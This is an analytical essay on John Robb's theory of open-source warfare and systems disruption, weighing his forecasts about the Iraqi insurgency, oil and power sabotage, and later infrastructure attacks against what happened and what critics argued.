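# John Robb's forecasts of networked conflict and how they turned out

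## Robb's theory of networked conflict and three views of his record

John Robb is an American military analyst who has argued since 2004 that small, loosely linked groups can outfight armies and cripple the economies of modern states. He graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 1985, trained as a pilot, worked on counterterrorism with special operations forces and left the service as a captain in 1992. He then worked as an internet analyst at Forrester Research, co-founded a company that rated online brokers, and in 2001 became president of UserLand Software, an early maker of blogging tools. In 2004 he started the blog *Global Guerrillas*, named after his term for the political or criminal groups he expected to fight states in new ways. His 2007 book, *Brave New War*, describes where he thought terrorism was heading and why he expected globalization to end. Since 2017 he has written a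 newsletter under the blog's name. The host of the Martyr Made podcast says he urged Robb to start it. Its summer 2026 issues cover drone warfare in Ukraine and Iran and American limits on access to AI models.

Robb's subject has widened from the war in Iraq to what he calls hollow states, which keep their laws and offices but have lost legitimacy and control, and later to networked tribalism, meaning political loyalties that form online around a shared identity or enemy. Readers disagree about his record. Some credit him with seeing a new kind of war before the Pentagon did. Others think he describes tactics well but explains little, or that he underestimated how sturdy states and markets were.

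### How small groups are supposed to beat states

Robb wanted to explain why the groups fighting the American occupation of Iraq kept improving their methods, even though there were dozens of them, many hated one another and nobody commanded them all. He took his model from software development. The programmer Eric Raymond, in his essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", had contrasted programs that a closed team designs from the top with programs such as Linux, which volunteers build in public, each free to copy and alter the others' work. Robb called the Iraqi insurgency a bazaar too, and its way of fighting open-source warfare.

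A blogger's copy of one of Robb's posts, *Open Source Warfare* (2005), preserves the rules he carried over. Guerrillas should try new attacks on new targets early and often, without waiting for a perfect plan. If enough groups try, one will find a way to break a difficult target, and the rest need only copy it. Rival groups are therefore a group's best allies, since they improve on its plans and make noise that hides it. Simple attacks are better than clever ones because more people can repeat them. The bazaar also depends on money. In passages that Shukla (2004) copied in October 2004, Robb described local and global "hot" money flowing to groups with different motives in a country whose state had collapsed. Once such a market forms, he wrote, it is "almost impossible to disrupt".

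Rivals join in because of what Robb, again borrowing from Raymond, calls a plausible promise. This is a goal, such as driving out an occupier, that is simple enough for everyone to share and believable enough to attract people. The rivals don't have to agree on what happens next, so a former army officer and a foreign jihadist can both want the Americans gone while wanting opposite kinds of government in Baghdad.

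In Robb's theory, the groups do damage through systems disruption, which means attacking networks such as oil, power or transport so that a cheap attack causes large economic losses. The ideal target is what Robb calls the systempunkt, a point whose destruction makes the whole system fail. In passages from his book reproduced in Lind's *Brave New War* (2007), Robb says that failure in an infrastructure network means broken flows and shortages, while in a market it means panic and inefficiency. His guerrillas stop short of total destruction. Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine and security consultant, explained in Small Wars Journal's *Global Guerrillas* (2007) that they try to keep the damage below the level that would provoke an overwhelming response, and let the costs pile up. Robb thought this would serve them better than repeating September 11. In Joyner's *Interview with Author John Robb*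 (2007), he said that symbolic terrorism has diminishing returns, so each attack has to be bigger or broader than the last to have the same effect.

Joyner's review of *Brave New War* (2007) sets out Robb's reasons for thinking that all this favors the weaker side. A classic insurgent wants to take over the state and so needs popular support, which a government can try to win back, for instance by holding elections. Robb's guerrillas only have to stop the government from delivering services. Killing their leaders achieves little, because the leaders do little of the planning. A few thousand dollars of sabotage can cost a state billions, and the saboteurs own no infrastructure for it to hit in return. Governments add to the harm by restricting their citizens and by spending heavily to prevent the last attack while the attackers move to softer targets. In an October 2005 op-ed, Robb also argued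 that insurgents who copy one another freely will innovate faster than a military bureaucracy.

Robb's argument combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Someone may accept that insurgents organize like a software project and still doubt that sabotage will bring down a state, or that what worked in Iraq will work in Europe. Much of the disagreement about Robb comes from critics and admirers judging different claims.

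### The case that he saw it early

Noah Shachtman of the military technology blog DefenseTech was among the first to make it, in *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005). A Marine major, David High, had just argued that Iraq had no real insurgency, only "a thousand disparate cabals" with competing motives. Shachtman, who had himself heard of more than 75 groups, accepted the description but drew a gloomier lesson from it. He reasoned that groups that share techniques online do not need a common ideology, and that killing the most visible leaders might even make the network more efficient.

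His evidence came from a *Washington Post* series on jihadist websites. Veterans posted advice there on bribing Syrian police, and would-be insurgents in the Sahara asked fighters in Iraq how to build bombs and got answers. The series supports Robb's claim about the spread of know-how. It is weaker evidence of cooperation among rivals, because much of the online network it described served a single faction, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's, and its users waited for statements from his official spokesman.

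Robb does well on timing. Shukla's copies show that he had written about the bazaar by October 2004, ten months before Shachtman's post and well before *Brave New War*. By 2007 the praise had spread. Hoffman called the book a "rather brilliant synthesis" and recommended it without reservation to students of irregular warfare. David Brooks devoted a *New York Times* column to it. Outside the Beltway's *Insurgent Advantage* quotes his conclusion that if the Iraqi insurgents won, "every bad guy on earth will study and learn their techniques".

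The most useful assessment comes from a skeptic, Marsh (2008). In *Robb, John, 2007. Brave New War*, a short notice in the *Journal of Peace Research*, he objected to much of the book but granted that Robb was right about two central features of the Iraqi insurgency: many disparate groups cooperated loosely and developed techniques together, and some of their most important attacks struck economic and public infrastructure. Lind, a conservative military theorist, also judged the open-source idea "wholly correct".

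Robb deserves only limited credit, for two reasons. First, his theory was, as Hoffman says, a synthesis. The analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whom Hoffman lists among the writers Robb drew on, had already argued that power was passing from hierarchies to networks of nonstate actors. Robb added a mechanism taken from software and an emphasis on the economics of sabotage. Second, in 2004 he was largely describing a war already under way. Almost everyone quoted here was praising him for seeing what was happening sooner than others did, which takes real skill but differs from forecasting.

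### Tactics without causes

The reviewer at MountainRunner, a national security blog, found *Brave New War* worth reading but considered it a book about tactics. Robb shows how guerrillas choose targets but says little about why they fight, or who shelters them and why. That gap matters more for a forecaster than for a tactician. A group that sabotages pipelines to hollow out the state has no reason to stop. If the group has a specific demand, the government can grant it or bargain over it, and the sabotage may end.

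The reviewer's main example was MEND, the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta, which attacked the Nigerian oil industry. Robb presented it as a case of guerrillas hollowing out a state. The reviewer objected that MEND actually demanded local reinvestment of resource income, pollution controls and more regional autonomy. By Robb's reasoning, the reviewer argued, Californians who once talked of splitting their state in two over money would also have been a guerrilla movement, except that they weren't violent. The reviewer was also unconvinced that the Minutemen, an American volunteer movement, were a sign that the nation-state was in decline even in the United States, as Robb claimed. Los Angeles police had turned migrants away at the California border in the 1930s, hundreds of miles outside their jurisdiction, and that had not meant the end of the state.

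In a June 2010 interview with Boing Boing, Robb still called MEND's campaign "a great example" of the warfare he had in mind. He said that Henry Okah, one of its leaders, had written to him the year before as an avid reader of the blog. The letter is some evidence that Robb had the methods right, but it doesn't show what MEND wanted. Robb's best defense is that he left motive out by design, since a bazaar works precisely because its members want different things. This is a good explanation of how such groups cooperate, but it doesn't explain when they quit.

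The interview also drew a charge of hype from Maria (2010) on the group blog Crooked Timber. *Money for old rope?* asked whether Michael Collins had not done much the same against the British around 1920. Maria rejected Robb's claim that the US military in 2004 had no idea what was beating it; plenty of officers understood guerrillas, she wrote, but counterinsurgency had gone out of fashion. She also said that she had not read the book. A commenter called ajay answered that Collins's force had a central command and central supply, relied more on guns and ambushes than on economic sabotage, and did not depend on modern communications. Maria replied that Collins had struggled to impose order on units that had formed themselves, and that he used the networks of his day well. Another commenter pointed out that the Irish Republican Army had planned a campaign of systems disruption in 1939. Judging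 by this exchange, what Robb described was less new than he claimed, but some of it was new. Each element had a precedent, but cheap communication made the combination faster and easier to copy.

Commenters at Small Wars Journal went further in January 2011, after the uprising in Tunisia. By then Robb's followers were applying "open source" to Tunisian protesters, Mexican drug cartels and the Taliban. A regular called Dayuhan complained that these cases had so little in common that the term no longer helped anyone understand them. The cartels, for instance, were hardly insurgents, since they were defending an arrangement that suited them against a government trying to change it. Even a commenter who called himself a fan of the idea said he found it useful only for describing a situation. An anonymous defender asked why, if such revolts were so ordinary, the intelligence agencies had missed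 this one. The question is fair, but it helps Robb only if he had named Tunisia beforehand, and the defender offered no such forecast.

Marsh also objected that Robb generalizes from Iraq to liberal democracies without showing that Iraq was typical. Iraq had endured dictatorship, three interstate wars and a crippling blockade, and Marsh thought it "probably a perfect environment" for this kind of insurgency. A fuller account of causes would have had to address these conditions.

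### Disruption and rule-making

Thomas Barnett, a strategist best known for *The Pentagon's New Map*, wanted the United States and its partners to draw badly connected countries into the world economy. He answered Robb's 2005 op-ed the day he read it, and Zenpundit's *OPEN-SOURCE WARFARE vs. PNM THEORY* preserves the core of his rebuttal: "don't confuse disruption capacity with rule-making capacity". Barnett argued that a small group can dominate a sudden crisis for a while, but only states have the resources to shape the years that follow. They do this by making rules that attract citizens and other states, which shrinks the territory in which guerrillas can operate, so he advised betting on the bigger network.

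Zenpundit's own author extended the argument to scale. He argued that a country such as Iraq or Chechnya may be isolated enough for a breakdown to run its course, but the world as a whole is not, because people everywhere keep trading and building, which matters more at larger scales. "Globalization trumps guerillas," he concluded. In effect, he accused Robb of counting the forces that pull the system apart and leaving out those that hold it together.

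Repair is the most concrete of those forces. Lind admired most of the book but doubted systems disruption. He noted that air forces have long believed they could win wars by bombing critical points, and that the raids on German ball-bearing plants in the Second World War showed why this seldom works, because the enemy reroutes, repairs and falls back on spare capacity. Glenn Reynolds made the same objection in City Journal, but warned that lean inventories and tight budgets had reduced that spare capacity. Marsh added that estimates of damage from blackouts count lost sales that may only have been postponed. Joyner, at Outside the Beltway, used Robb's own reasoning about terrorism against him, arguing that societies adjust to disruption, so saboteurs, like terrorists, must keep escalating. Joyner still gave guerrillas the advantage because breaking things is easier than building them.

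In the part of his reply to Barnett that Zenpundit quoted, Robb said they were both optimists about the future: "Our dispute is solely on how we get there." Barnett thought nobody had seriously tried state-led nation-building in Iraq, while Robb thought Iraq was the best attempt that approach could produce. This disagreement is substantial, and later attempts at nation-building can provide evidence about it. But in the quoted passage, Robb answers the accusation of pessimism and doesn't address Barnett's distinction between disrupting and governing.

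The optimism also makes Robb's forecast hard to test. Zenpundit's 2007 review, *BRAVE NEW WAR*, called the book the must-read of the year and observed that Robb bet heavily on breakdown but expected it to end in greater resilience and a burst of innovation. Because the forecast has no dates, either a collapse or a recovery would support it.

### Scoring the forecasts

During a later exchange between the two men, a commenter on Zenpundit's *THE BARNETT AND ROBB SHOW* wished somebody would make them say how likely they thought each outcome was. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of past forecasting exercises, found that long-range forecasts seldom come with a stated level of confidence, are often too imprecise to judge, and usually lack a baseline that would show how hard they were to get right.

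Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored individual forecasters anyway, by grading the old predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credited him with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%. Most predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler, were too vague to grade. Luu found that poor forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject and to advertise a few successes to sell their next predictions, while the better ones knew their field deeply and learned from their errors. Robb resembles both types. He has applied one idea first to Iraq and then to American politics, but he had also worked in counterterrorism and software before he combined the two fields.

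No comparable count of Robb's forecasts seems to exist. The published assessments are mostly reviews, endorsements and arguments between bloggers, and many of the reviewers did not much care whether he would turn out to be right. Automatic Ballpoint's *Brave New War* (2010) is typical. It praises the groundwork but allows that the predictions may not come true. Robb partly encouraged this attitude in his preface, where he invites readers to treat the book as a buffet and leave what they dislike. But in the 2010 interview he described his theories as "predictive", and so accepted that they could be judged by whether their predictions came true.

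A fair test has four steps.

1. Quote the claim in Robb's own words, with its date.
2. Ask whether it could have failed. In June 2010 he said that the middle-class way of life and government safety nets would be "nearly gone in less than a decade", which events could contradict by 2020. In the same interview he said that large-scale governance was "on the way out", which has no deadline.
3. Ask whether others were already saying it. A forecast can be correct and still show no special foresight.
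4. Compare it with what happened.

A claim counts as a hit if events matched its substance, a partial hit if they matched its direction but differed in scale, place or timing, and a miss if they went against it. A claim that nothing could contradict is untestable, and one that is not yet due is pending.

Gaps in the evidence complicate the first step. Typepad, which hosted the original blog, announced that access to "blogs, and all associated content" would end after September 30, 2025, according to Pixel Envy's *Typepad Is Shutting Down Next Month* (2025). Outside web archives, then, many of the early posts survive only where somebody copied them. A dated copy is good evidence that Robb had written the words by that day. But people copy what strikes them, and admirers copy what looks right, so his failed forecasts were more likely to disappear, and any success rate calculated from the surviving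 posts would overstate his accuracy. Excerpts can also omit the original caveats. It is safer to judge each claim separately and to rely on the book, the op-ed and the interviews, whose wording is fixed.

One of Robb's forecasts survives because his anonymous defender pasted it into the Small Wars Journal thread on the evening of January 24, 2011. Robb had written that the Tunisian revolt grew out of food and energy price shocks, extreme corruption and extreme connectivity, that these conditions were becoming common, and that "we will see many more situations like this in the future". Mass protests began in Egypt the next day, and revolts in Libya and Syria followed within weeks. But Robb named no country and set no deadline, and that same night Dayuhan, a critic of the theory, compared predicting another such uprising to predicting the sunrise. The forecast counts as a partial hit and earns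 little credit for foresight.

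## Iraq: the open-source insurgency and the attacks on oil and power

Robb's op-ed *The Open-Source War*, published in the *New York Times* on 15 October 2005, offers the best test of his theory on the war that inspired it. In it he made several claims that the next few years could prove right or wrong. He asked how the Pentagon should measure its progress in Iraq, concluded that the war was going badly, and reviewed the remaining strategies. The only one he thought likely to work was to give up the state's monopoly on violence and let Shiite and Kurdish militias fight the insurgents, most of whom were Sunni Arabs.

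### Killing insurgents and their leaders

Robb began with a discrepancy in the military's figures. The military said that it killed or captured 1,000 to 3,000 insurgents a month, yet it put their total strength at only 12,000 to 20,000. By those figures, it had already removed several times as many insurgents as it thought existed. Robb suggested that there might be far more insurgents than the Pentagon thought, or that they might form a network of small, independent groups that was "virtually immune to attrition and decapitation" because the survivors would keep recombining. The first explanation could account for the insurgency's survival without network theory.

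He seems to have believed both. According to Polizeros' *The Open-Source War*, a blogger's annotated copy of the op-ed, Robb put the number of hardcore participants at about 163,000. Later events suggest that the official figure of 20,000 was indeed too low. In *Testing the surge* (*International Security*, 2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro report that about 100,000 men had joined the Sons of Iraq, local guard units on the American payroll, by the end of 2007. Not all of them had been insurgents, but former insurgents supplied much of the units' fighting strength. A movement of 20,000 is unlikely to have supplied that many men, though this doesn't confirm Robb's own number.

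Events at first supported Robb's claim about leaders. American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006, but the war got worse, and by August civilian deaths were averaging more than 1,500 a month. Musings on Iraq (2008), a blog on Iraqi politics, adds that Zarqawi's death did help the Americans negotiate with insurgents who had opposed him. Attrition also did little in this period. According to Cosmonaut's history of the insurgency, *The Cradle of Civilization on Fire* (2025), American operations in 2005 suppressed al-Qaeda in Iraq only in the areas where they took place and only while they lasted.

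This changed in 2007, when insurgents who had switched sides told the Americans who their former comrades were and where to find them, and the holdouts began to suffer losses they could not replace. Biddle and his co-authors write in a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center that American reinforcements were making slow progress in some areas even before the Sunnis there switched sides. Attrition could therefore work, though with very heavy losses. Robb's claim was partly right, since it described the year and a half after he made it well but failed after that.

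### The split that Robb ruled out

Robb saw "few visible fault lines" among the insurgents, citing how little the groups fought one another. He wrote that the military would not find a political way to break off parts of the movement, particularly if the new constitution kept former members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party out of government.

Divisions among the insurgents were already visible when the op-ed appeared. Biddle and colleagues count four failed attempts by Sunni tribes to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq before one succeeded, and at least two of the four predate the op-ed. The Albu Nimr tribe approached the Americans in early 2004. In the spring of 2005, tribesmen around al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, formed the Hamza Brigade, which al-Qaeda had driven from the town by September. The most ambitious attempt, the Anbar People's Council, started six weeks after the op-ed and included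 many disaffected insurgents. Al-Qaeda bombed one of its police recruitment drives in January 2006, killing seventy people, and by the end of the month had killed almost half of the council's founding elders. Robb had taken the lack of infighting as a sign of common purpose, but fear was probably part of the reason for it.

The successful attempt began near Ramadi in the autumn of 2006, when Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha agreed to help an American brigade in return for protection. The American Interest (2010) traces this revolt, the Awakening, to fighting around al-Qaim early that year and calls it the decisive event of the war. It had spread to Baghdad by mid-2007. The Americans paid each fighter about $300 a month, and most of the secular Sunni insurgency had joined by the end of the year. Iraq's parliament did not pass a law easing the ban on former Baathists until January 2008, so the split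 happened even under the condition that Robb thought made it least likely, and his forecast was clearly wrong.

Civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to about 500 in December, and American military deaths fell from 126 to 23. The obvious rival explanation for the decline is the surge, the roughly 30,000 additional troops that President George W. Bush announced in January 2007, together with new methods that put soldiers in small bases among the population.

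To separate the effects of the surge and the Awakening, Biddle and colleagues used military records of 193,264 violent incidents and seventy interviews with coalition officers. In 38 areas, they compared the trend in violence during the three months before a Sons of Iraq unit formed with the trend during the three months after. Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of the 38. On average, the monthly decline grew from 2.5 to 5.8 percent of the area's peak level. They concluded that neither the surge nor the Awakening would have been enough alone, because the troops protected the defectors, who exposed the remaining insurgents.

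A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same months, and fourteen areas did not fit the pattern. Minkov and Tikuisis re-examined the incident records in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq* and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of "Testing The Surge"* (2012) argued that the article misread the fighting in Baghdad and left out important causes, while Long War Journal's *'Why the violence … declined in Iraq,' 5 years later* (2012) largely agreed with it. The dispute matters much less for judging Robb's forecasts than for deciding how much credit American strategy deserves, because a large part of the insurgency had changed sides whatever the surge contributed.

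Robb had also doubted that the Americans could out-innovate the insurgents, and he was partly right. New methods alone would probably not have been enough. But individual commanders tried such methods in Tal Afar in 2005 and Ramadi in 2006, and General David Petraeus imposed them across Iraq in 2007. A hierarchy can be slow to accept a good idea but still spread it quickly once someone at the top accepts it.

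One reading of the Awakening suits Robb better. He had written in the op-ed that an open-source movement often falls apart once it reaches its goal. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Surrender in Al Anbar province* (2008) argued that the Sunni leaders had in effect won, since the Americans stopped fighting them, gave up control of their territory, and paid and armed their men. On this view the insurgents went home because they had succeeded, not because anyone had split them. A commenter who had fought in Iraq until early 2006 replied that defeated armies do not move freely around a province, and contrasted Anbar with Basra, where the British could barely patrol. The tribes' earlier attempts to leave the alliance also count against this reading. They were trying to leave in 2004 and 2005, before the Americans had made any such concessions, but they lacked protection.

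Robb's idea of the plausible promise, the simple goal that holds rivals together, explains the split better than his op-ed did. Musings on Iraq recounts how Zarqawi's successor, Abu Ayyub al-Masri, kept creating umbrella organizations, insisted on leading them all and killed people who refused to follow. Groups that had agreed only on driving out the Americans now had to accept al-Qaeda's rule as well. Field notes published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describe local men who became "accidental" guerrillas early in the war and turned on al-Qaeda in 2007. Someone applying the theory carefully in 2005 might have predicted the split, but Robb predicted the opposite.

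### Militias as a counterinsurgency

Robb thought Shiite and Kurdish militias would probably succeed because they had local knowledge, strong motivation and few constraints. He said similar forces had shown this in El Salvador and Colombia. He was right about local knowledge, which made the Sons of Iraq valuable. But they were mostly Sunnis, although a witness quoted by The American Prospect told the Senate that the approach later spread to many Shiites. Robb's militia forecast was therefore partly right. The Awakening supports his view that militias can work, but he misjudged the sectarian divisions, and the method succeeded with largely different people.

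The Shiite militias he had in mind did a great deal of fighting, much of it against civilians. After al-Qaeda bombed a Shiite shrine in Samarra in February 2006, the Mahdi Army of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr pushed into mixed districts of Baghdad and then into Sunni ones. By mid-2007 it had driven the Sunni residents out of perhaps half of a district that had housed more than 1.5 million people. Munson (2013), in *Why Did Violence Decline During the US "Surge" in Iraq?*, counts the Shiite victory in this civil war among the critical causes of the later calm. That is the best evidence for Robb's forecast as he wrote it, since a losing side has good reason to seek American protection. Biddle and colleagues found, however, that each conquest moved the fighting to the next neighborhood. The militias contributed to the calm partly by ceasing to fight, since Sadr's ceasefire of August 2007 helped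 to end the violence.

Robb also correctly expected the militias to create enough "controlled chaos" for Washington to claim victory and leave. By 2009 the Congressional Research Service described the war as apparently winding down, and the last American troops left in December 2011, though others returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State. Zenpundit's author said he had foreseen a similar "controlled civil war" ten months before Robb's op-ed.

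His warning that the militias might persist for decades has also come true. In 2016 Iraq's parliament made the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella body dominated by Shiite militias, part of the state's armed forces. In 2025, twenty years after the op-ed, the body had more than 100,000 members on the public payroll. The Badr Organization, one of the militias Robb named, was still among its most powerful groups, and the Kurdish peshmerga still defended their own region. The forecast was correct but easy to make, because Badr dated from the 1980s and the peshmerga were older still. The Sunni units did worse. They worked with American forces from 2006 through 2011, according to Small Wars Journal, and lost their backing when those forces left.

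Robb wrote that violence would probably keep escalating even if the Americans withdrew at once, because the insurgents had begun trying to bring down the Iraqi government. This forecast can't be tested because the Americans stayed, though the civil war of 2006 suggests that he understood the danger.

Robb was slow to notice the change. In April 2007, *The illusion of negative proof in incomplete operational demonstrations*, a post on the intelligence-analysis blog Kent's Imperative, criticized him for judging the surge by single events such as an attack on the Iraqi parliament. The blogger pointed out that Sunni insurgents in Anbar were already fighting al-Qaeda. Recorded attacks across Iraq began to fall the following month. A Zenpundit commenter had made a similar complaint in October 2005, when Robb wrote about a blackout in Baghdad on the day of the constitutional referendum without mentioning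 how little else the insurgents had managed.

By February 2008 Robb had published a post on the Awakening called "Open Source Counter-insurgency?". The title echoes the strategy he had proposed in 2005, so he evidently connected the two. But in the 2010 interview that Maria quoted at Crooked Timber, he still summed up his theory as showing how guerrillas could defeat "even a global superpower", without mentioning that the United States had ended up paying many of Iraq's guerrillas.

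### How leaderless the insurgency was

In February 2006, Robb wrote that networks of peers have "levels of innovation and resilience that rigid hierarchies can't match" (quoted in Polizeros, *the iraq insurgency*, 2006). *Common Ecology Quantifies Human Insurgency* (*Nature*, 2009) is the best-known quantitative support for this picture. In it, Juan Camilo Bohorquez, Sean Gourley and colleagues examined the size and timing of 54,679 violent events in nine insurgencies, including those in Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia.

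They found that the number of people killed per attack followed nearly the same pattern everywhere. The likelihood of an attack is roughly inversely proportional to its death toll raised to the power of 2.5, so an attack that kills a hundred people is about 300 times less likely than one that kills ten. Their model reproduces this pattern without a central command. In it, insurgents form groups that merge and break apart, and a group's size determines how much damage it can do. The groups decide when to act by responding to shared information, much as financial traders do.

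The model is compatible with Robb's theory because it shows that a leaderless insurgency could produce the observed pattern, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Many different processes produce distributions of this shape. Bohorquez and colleagues noted that the death tolls of whole wars between 1816 and 1980 approximately follow one too. Hierarchical armies fought most of those wars. The counts also rely heavily on press reports, which tend to miss small attacks.

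Evidence about particular organizations suggests more hierarchy than Robb allowed. In February 2005 Iraqi officials told James Glanz of the *New York Times* that someone was centrally directing the sabotage around Baghdad. The oil minister called it "sort of a command-room operation" (*Insurgents Wage Precise Attacks on Baghdad Fuel*, 2005). An American officer thought there was a plan for the Baghdad region but doubted that it covered the whole country. These were inferences from the pattern of attacks, and groups copying one another could have produced a similar one.

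Al-Qaeda in Iraq is a stronger counterexample. According to the U.S. Army's *Counterinsurgency lessons from Iraq*, it gradually took over the resistance in Anbar. Cosmonaut goes further, describing an "almost complete absorption" of the whole Sunni insurgency, which is hard to believe because other insurgent groups were independent enough to fight al-Qaeda in 2006. But al-Qaeda itself was centralized, unlike a bazaar. *Foundations of the Islamic State* (2016), a study of its captured records by the American policy institute RAND, describes a central administration whose departments had provincial counterparts, with payrolls, expense accounts and rules about who could spend what.

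Robb's leaderless model was partly right. It fit the insurgency as a whole in 2005, when many groups fought without a common commander, but he was wrong to assume that the insurgency's strength came only from being leaderless. Its most formidable group ran a bureaucracy, and despite losing Zarqawi in 2006 and al-Masri in 2010, that group captured Mosul in 2014 as the Islamic State. The insurgents' ability to recover is weak evidence for Robb's model, because a bureaucracy can survive a leader's death by appointing a successor, just as a network can survive because nobody depends on him.

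### Attacks on oil and power

The sabotage campaign in Iraq was well under way when Robb started writing about it, so he did not forecast it. The Institute for the Analysis of Global Security, a Washington research group, kept a log of incidents, which JOIFF's *Iraq Pipeline Watch* (2008) reproduces. The log begins on 12 June 2003 and lists 37 incidents by the end of that year, before *Global Guerrillas* existed, and 118 by 12 September 2004. The oil ministry registered 264 acts of sabotage in 2004 alone.

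The attacks did serious damage. Luft (2004), in *Iraq's Oil Sector One Year After Liberation*, reported that exports fell to 860,000 barrels a day in May 2004, about half their recent level. In mid-June, attacks temporarily stopped all exports from the south. Each day without the northern export pipeline cost Iraq $7 million, and even a failed attack in the south that April cost about $40 million in lost revenue. Oil brought in $8 billion in 2003, and Luft expected no more than $15 billion in 2004. Before the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz had spoken of $50 billion to $100 billion over two or three years. Sabotage caused much of the shortfall, though the pipelines were also old and neglected.

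Oil and electricity depended on each other, so damage to one spread to the other. One attack in June 2004 cut the national grid's output by a tenth. Glanz reported that by early 2005 sabotage had helped push electricity production below its prewar level for a while, despite billions of dollars in repairs. He also reported that an attack in January had left most of Baghdad with little or no running water for more than a week. These cases fit Robb's account of systems disruption well, since small attacks caused losses far beyond the site of the damage.

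Robb deserves some credit for stressing early how easily saboteurs could cause chaos. A blogger who reposted Glanz's report the day it appeared, in a post also titled *Insurgents Wage Precise Attacks on Baghdad Fuel* (2005), wrote that Robb had "often emphasized" this. But Luft had already warned in June 2004 that Iraqi pipeline sabotage might become a model for attacks in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere.

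Shortly after the op-ed, Robb made his own forecast in a follow-up that Polizeros copied. He wrote that systems disruption was growing exponentially, was still in an early phase, and would bring "a world of hurt" when it took off. The Iraqi counts available by then showed little sign of such growth. The ministry's total for 2004 averages 22 acts of sabotage a month, and the ministry recorded just over 30 in roughly the first seven weeks of 2005, about the same rate.

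Disruption did not accelerate later in Iraq either, so the forecast was wrong there. Oil production passed 3 million barrels a day in 2012 and exceeded 4 million in 2016, even though the Islamic State had overrun much of the north two years earlier. Most of the growth came from the south, far from the main fighting. Iraq still fell well short of the 6 million barrels a day that prewar optimists had hoped for by 2010, and sabotage had scared off investors and delayed its development by years. A commenter in Maria's thread had argued in 2010 that sabotage worked in Iraq because the authorities were weak, the saboteurs numerous and the infrastructure already poor. The recovery of oil output as security improved fits that explanation. Electricity shortages, however, continued into the 2020s, long after the sabotage campaign, as demand outgrew supply and power plants came to depend on gas from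 Iran.

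## Infrastructure attacks beyond Iraq, hollow states and the end of globalization

In *The Coming Urban Terror*, a 2007 City Journal essay, Robb called Iraq "a petri dish for modern conflict", where small groups were learning to beat modern societies. He expected systems disruption to spread beyond Iraq, certainly to the megacities of the developing world and also to the West. Police had just stopped a plot against the fuel supply of New York's Kennedy airport, and he wrote that more attempts would follow, "with higher and higher rates of success".

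Robb argued that city networks depend on a few heavily connected hubs and on one another, so a failure in one place can spread faster than anyone can respond. His example was the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, an accident that did $6.4 billion in damage. He also said that London, Madrid and Moscow had already seen systems disruption. These are weak precedents because the bombers attacked crowded trains to kill passengers, which is closer to the symbolic terrorism he considered outdated.

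### Attacks on oil outside Iraq

*Is the Sky Falling*, by Mihalka and Anderson, provided a first check in 2008. It found that only 23 of almost 2,000 international terrorist incidents between 1999 and 2006 involved utilities. But its count of all attacks on energy infrastructure, including domestic ones, almost doubled each year after 2003, which fits Robb's forecasts better. Such attacks had become routine in the insurgencies in Colombia, Iraq and Pakistan, but most did little damage, and terrorists disrupted the oil market less than hurricanes did. Militants in Nigeria did more damage, cutting oil production by as much as 600,000 barrels a day in early 2006, but the price of oil rose only briefly, probably because other producers had spare capacity.

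The study was mainly about al-Qaeda, so it doesn't refute a forecast about other small groups. Nigeria remains Robb's best case outside Iraq. Attacks there fell sharply after the government offered the militants an amnesty and payments in 2009. When a new group resumed the attacks in 2016, oil output dropped to its lowest level in decades. The amnesty supports MountainRunner's objection that a government can bargain with saboteurs who want something specific.

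Saudi Arabia shows what a single large attack on oil infrastructure can do. Mihalka and Anderson quote the former CIA officer Robert Baer, who predicted that a serious attack on the Abqaiq processing plant would cut its output from 6.8 million barrels a day to about one million for two months. Al-Qaeda attacked the plant in February 2006 but could not get inside. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field, and the country lost 5.7 million barrels a day, about half its production. Baer was nearly right about the size of the loss but wrong about how long it would last, because the Saudis restored most of the output within weeks. The Houthis, the armed movement that governs much of Yemen, claimed responsibility, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and several European governments blamed Iran. If they were right, the successful attack was the work of a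 state rather than a guerrilla group.

### Western power grids

Reports of attacks on the United States power grid have risen, but the totals are misleading. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Humpal, 2026) cites a Department of Homeland Security figure of 163 physical attacks in 2022, 77 percent more than the year before. Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) lists 80 acts of vandalism, 57 reports of suspicious activity, 25 physical attacks and one act of sabotage. These also total 163, so about a third of the "attacks" may have been only suspicious behavior. *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024) counted 185 reports in 2023, another record. Incidents on the western grid rose from 107 in 2023 to 220 in 2024, but *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), by WECC, which oversees that grid's reliability, attributes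 most of the increase to one organization that reported many more minor incidents.

The worst recent case, in North Carolina in December 2022, left about 45,000 customers without power. Nobody has caught the attackers, so their motive is unknown. Weeks later, on Christmas Day, two men blacked out thousands of homes in Washington state and did at least $3 million in damage. One of them said they had wanted to burgle a business. Michael Ball, head of the power industry's information-sharing center, told Congress that physical attacks had interrupted service but that the effects had so far been local (*Testimony of Michael Ball*, 2025).

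Humpal's data are a better test of Robb's forecasts because they leave out ordinary crime. He found 194 extremist attacks and plots against American infrastructure and related businesses between 1970 and mid-2025. They averaged about six a year in the 1990s, two or three a year in the 2010s and nearly seven a year since 2020. Extremist sabotage became rarer in the decade after Robb's essay and increased only later. The recent rise is uncertain because the data include foiled plots, and public records of those have improved.

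The methods did not come from Iraq either, since American groups used them before the war. Environmental and animal-rights activists were responsible for 142 of the 194 cases, most of them before 2007. They worked in independent cells that shared a name but had no common command, a model Robb would recognize as open-source warfare. Far-right groups later borrowed both the model and some of the techniques.

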